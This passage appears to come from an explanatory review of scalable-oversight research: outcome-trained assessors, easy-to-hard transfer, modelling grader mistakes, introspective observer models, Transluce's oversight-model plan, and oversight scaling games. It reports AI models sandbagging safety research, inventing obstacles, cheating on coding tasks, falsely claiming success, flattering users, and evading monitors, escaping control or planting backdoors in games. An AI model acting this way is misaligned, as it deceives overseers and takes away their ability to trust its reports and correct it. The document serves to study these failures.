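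With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubts that this is enough for a considered opinion. More importantly, the labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody ran the experiments to see which proposals would have worked. A model that disagrees with the labels may have poor judgement, or it may sometimes be right when the researchers are wrong. An assessor trained on such labels would learn to predict the researchers' taste.

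### Outcomes that need no human judgement

One way to address the label problem is to train assessors on outcomes that people don't have to judge. Proof-checking software can verify a proof that no person could follow, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. In the coding example, developers could attack the encryption programs automatically and record which ones failed. An assessor trained on those records could learn that the agent succeeds on only 40% of such programs.

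Hidden checks of this kind can expose failures that monitors miss. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on its own model, Astra. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that, on safety tasks, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the sessions where it occurred. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks and scored its work against a list of requirements that it could not access. Astra met about 10% of the requirements when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as work on AI capabilities.

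When nobody can measure an outcome directly, judgements of finished work are a partial substitute. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a conference and labels them with the reviewers' soundness scores. The reviewers had read the finished papers, so they had more information than a model given only the proposal, but their scores are still opinions.

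Delayed outcomes also cause problems. If people discover only half of the encryption flaws within two years, records from that time would show a failure rate of 30% instead of 60%, because undiscovered flaws count as successes. The records would also describe an old version of the agent, and retraining the agent even once can make an assessor out of date.

The main limit is that many important questions have no such outcome. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that developers can delegate research tasks with easily verifiable numerical results even to AI systems they don't trust. People still have to decide which numbers matter, and some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A checkable proxy can also be misleading. An assessor could predict the results of an honesty test perfectly and still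 be useless if the test doesn't measure honesty.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Developers could also train an assessor on cases that people can judge and rely on it for harder ones. Suppose graders can reliably judge coding tasks up to level 3 on a difficulty scale, and the agent succeeds on 97% of tasks at level 1, 93% at level 2 and 85% at level 3. The log-odds of success fall by about 0.87 per level. If this trend continues, the agent will succeed on about 70% of tasks at level 4 and 50% at level 5.

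For hard tasks, this method needs only difficulty ratings, not grades. In the encryption example, it could correct the assessor's overconfidence if graders recognised the tasks as difficult, even though they couldn't find the flaws. But the records can't show whether the trend continues. An agent might fail almost every task at level 5 because those tasks all need a skill that easier tasks never test.

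The published results on transfer are mixed. On new benchmarks, assessors that used difficulty ratings ranked questions somewhat less well, while a forest that used word embeddings fell below chance. The researchers could measure the decline because they had labels for the new cases, but a similar decline could go unnoticed on tasks beyond human judgement.

A subject may also behave differently on hard tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The paper notes that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. The type of task also matters. An assessor trained only on Astra's capabilities tasks would have predicted a completion rate of 16% for the matched safety tasks, when the true rate was 10%.

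The paper suggests studying transfer on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, much like Bowman and colleagues' medical-advice example. Researchers could train an assessor on cases that non-experts grade correctly, then have experts check its predictions on the rest. Good results would make transfer more plausible, but they wouldn't show whether it extends to tasks that no expert can judge.

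### Modelling the graders' mistakes

Developers may be able to learn from incorrect grades if they know how graders go wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. The hand sometimes stopped in front of a ball, and people watching a video believed it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating. A developer who knew what the viewers believed could interpret the rating as approval of grasping.

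In their theory, a grader values certain features of an output. Let fᵢ be the amount of feature i that is really present, bᵢ the amount the grader believes is present, and wᵢ how much the grader values it. Then

grade = Σ bᵢwᵢ, but true value = Σ fᵢwᵢ

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a grader who misses a security flaw in a piece of code. Here is a simplified version with invented grades.

| Program | Really present | Grader believes | Grade |
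|---|---|---|---|
| A | works | works | 3 |
| B | works, simple | works, simple | 4 |
| C | works, security flaw | works | 3 |
| D | works, security flaw | works, security flaw | −2 |

A developer who has only the grades for A, B and C, and assumes that graders notice everything, will conclude that a security flaw makes no difference, because A and C have the same grade. If the developer also knows what the grader believed, they can work out that working code is worth 3 points and simplicity 1, but not the value of a security flaw, because the grader never noticed one.

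The grader noticed the flaw in program D and gave it −2, so a flaw must be worth −5. The developer can now correct the grade for C from 3 to −2 without anyone grading it again. Lang and Forré prove more generally that grades determine the true value of every possible output if the combinations of features that graders believe they have observed are varied enough to reconstruct all the combinations that can really occur.

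The method requires someone to know both what the grader believed and that program C contains a flaw. The theory recovers what graders value but doesn't find the flaws they miss. Lang and Forré therefore also consider belief models that are flexible enough to represent the grader's concepts without matching them exactly. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models but have not tested this.

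Developers of an assessor could try a simpler correction, dividing the recorded failure rate by the share of flaws that graders catch. If graders catch 10% of encryption flaws and raise no false alarms, a recorded failure rate of 6% means a true rate of 6%/0.1 = 60%. If developers wrongly believed that graders catch 50%, they would estimate a rate of only 12%. They could measure that share by planting flaws in programs, but only flaws that people or existing tools know how to create, and a highly capable subject could make other kinds of mistakes.

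### Training a model to report on itself

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking about a model's behaviour instead of the quality of its work. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) adds a separate role, the observer, to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and the assistant never receives these questions or answers. Because the two roles share weights, the observer can use the internal computations that produced the assistant's reply.

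The researchers trained the observer on questions with answers they could check. For some, the observer saw only a user's prompt and had to predict something about the assistant's reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote these questions and their answers from five sampled replies. For others, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting reply. In a later stage, the observer estimated how likely a behaviour would be after a given change to the prompt, and the researchers rewarded it according to the Brier score. Between these steps, they trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour.

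They then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that it had not trained on: changing an ethical judgement to please the user, giving false answers to science questions in a dangerous context, cheating on coding tasks, falsely claiming to have run code or to be human, and letting irrelevant information about values shift numerical estimates. The table gives the average AUROC for the observer and the alternatives.

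| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Decoder that translates the assistant's activations into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, an outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
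| Nemotron 3 Super, trained in the same way | 0.647 |

The researchers take the last two results as evidence that sharing weights helps. Both outside models are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and were trained on the same data, but they lacked access to the assistant's internal computations. However, both also did worse than the outside monitor, which had no such training, so the training may have worked poorly on them for other reasons.

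The observer's lead also depends on how it answers. The table's figures come from the probabilities it assigns to fixed answer choices. When it reasoned in writing and then stated a probability, its AUROC was 0.823, about the same as the 0.822 of GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model.

Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor by other methods. The score for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, almost level with the observer's 0.899 on the newly trained assistant. The outside monitor's score rose only from 0.828 to 0.848. The assistant may have learned to report on itself more accurately, or its internal representations may have become easier to decode. Its misbehaviour may also have become more obvious in the transcript, but then the outside monitor should probably have gained more. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Despite these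 gains, most methods got worse at detecting cheating on coding tasks and false claims about running code or being human.

The observer resembles an assessor when it predicts a reply in advance, but in the five tests it received the complete transcript, so the results concern reactive prediction. The study covers one model with its reasoning switched off, and the test of cheating has only 40 cases. The study doesn't include models that developers deliberately trained to hide an objective. Testing such models would matter because an observer that shares a misaligned assistant's weights might also share its faults. The researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports because this could teach it to evade the observer.

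This approach reduces the label problem because researchers can measure many kinds of misbehaviour without knowing the right answer. If a model changes its judgement when a user disagrees, comparing its replies with and without the disagreement reveals the change. But this comparison would not reveal an error in the judgement itself. If Qwen judged a flawed encryption program to be secure, it would give the same answer with or without pressure, and the observer could accurately report that judgement without detecting the flaw.

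### Transluce's plan for an oversight model

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, proposes a much larger version of this idea. Transluce wants to train an oversight model on the results of a very large number of experiments on one subject model. It has published a plan but no results.

Each experiment would be a short computer program. One of Transluce's examples tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the subject twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A judge model rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

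The oversight model would learn to predict what such programs report. Because the program gives its result before the description of the tasks, the model would also learn to infer the tasks from the result. Someone could tell it that the scores had dropped, ask which kinds of tasks were likely to cause this, and then run the program on those tasks to check the answer.

Transluce estimates that it could adapt about 100,000 programs from machine-learning papers, taking around ten experiments from each of 10,000 papers. With about 10,000 inputs per program, this would give a billion training examples, or roughly a trillion tokens. Transluce plans to start with about 10,000 examples of individual tasks and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then test whether training on about 100 tasks at once improves performance on each. Later stages would use up to 10 million examples and models of around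 100 billion parameters, followed by reinforcement learning on harder searches and training to answer questions in ordinary language.

The plan is attractive because the labels come from running the programs, so people don't have to grade anything. But many of the programs rely on a judge model, so Transluce's claim that such training data can never be wrong is true only in a narrow sense. If the subject sabotaged its work too subtly for the judge to detect, the program would correctly record that the judge's scores had not dropped, and the oversight model would learn that there was no sandbagging. The plan would work best for questions that a program can answer without judging quality, such as how an edit changes the subject's activations. Repeating the experiments for every new subject would also take a great deal of computing power.

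### How large a capability gap an overseer can manage

An observer that shares its subject's weights improves along with the subject, but a separate overseer can fall behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this gap by having language models play games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

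p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_G is the overseer's rating in the game and E_H is its opponent's. The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when the opponent is 400 points ahead.

The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. General ability may count for more in one game than in another. If the opponent gains only 50 points in the game for every 100 points of general ability, a 400-point lead in general ability gives it a 200-point lead in the game. If the two players would otherwise be equal, the overseer then has a 24% chance of winning.

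The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | overseer | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | find a hidden fault in a program | opponent | 10.0% |
| Mafia | identify the secret killer in a group | overseer | 13.5% |
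| Debate | choose the right answer after two models argue | overseer | 51.7% |

Debate is no better than the other games for an overseer this far behind, because a judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Judges improved with general ability but debaters did not, so a more capable judge could still be useful.

Backdoor Code is the closest to the encryption example. More capable models succeeded more often at planting faults, but mainly because more of their faults worked as intended. Among the faults that worked, those from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. The faults were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, so this result may not hold for subtler faults.

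The estimates already assume the best possible use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and four steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps helped in games that favoured the overseer, while a single step was best in games that favoured the opponent.

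These percentages come from lines fitted to the results of 2025 models prompted to play their roles, so they don't forecast how often real oversight will fail. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure what people like in an answer. The overseers were general-purpose models with no training on their opponents' past results, so the experiments don't show whether an assessor with good evaluation records could manage a larger gap.
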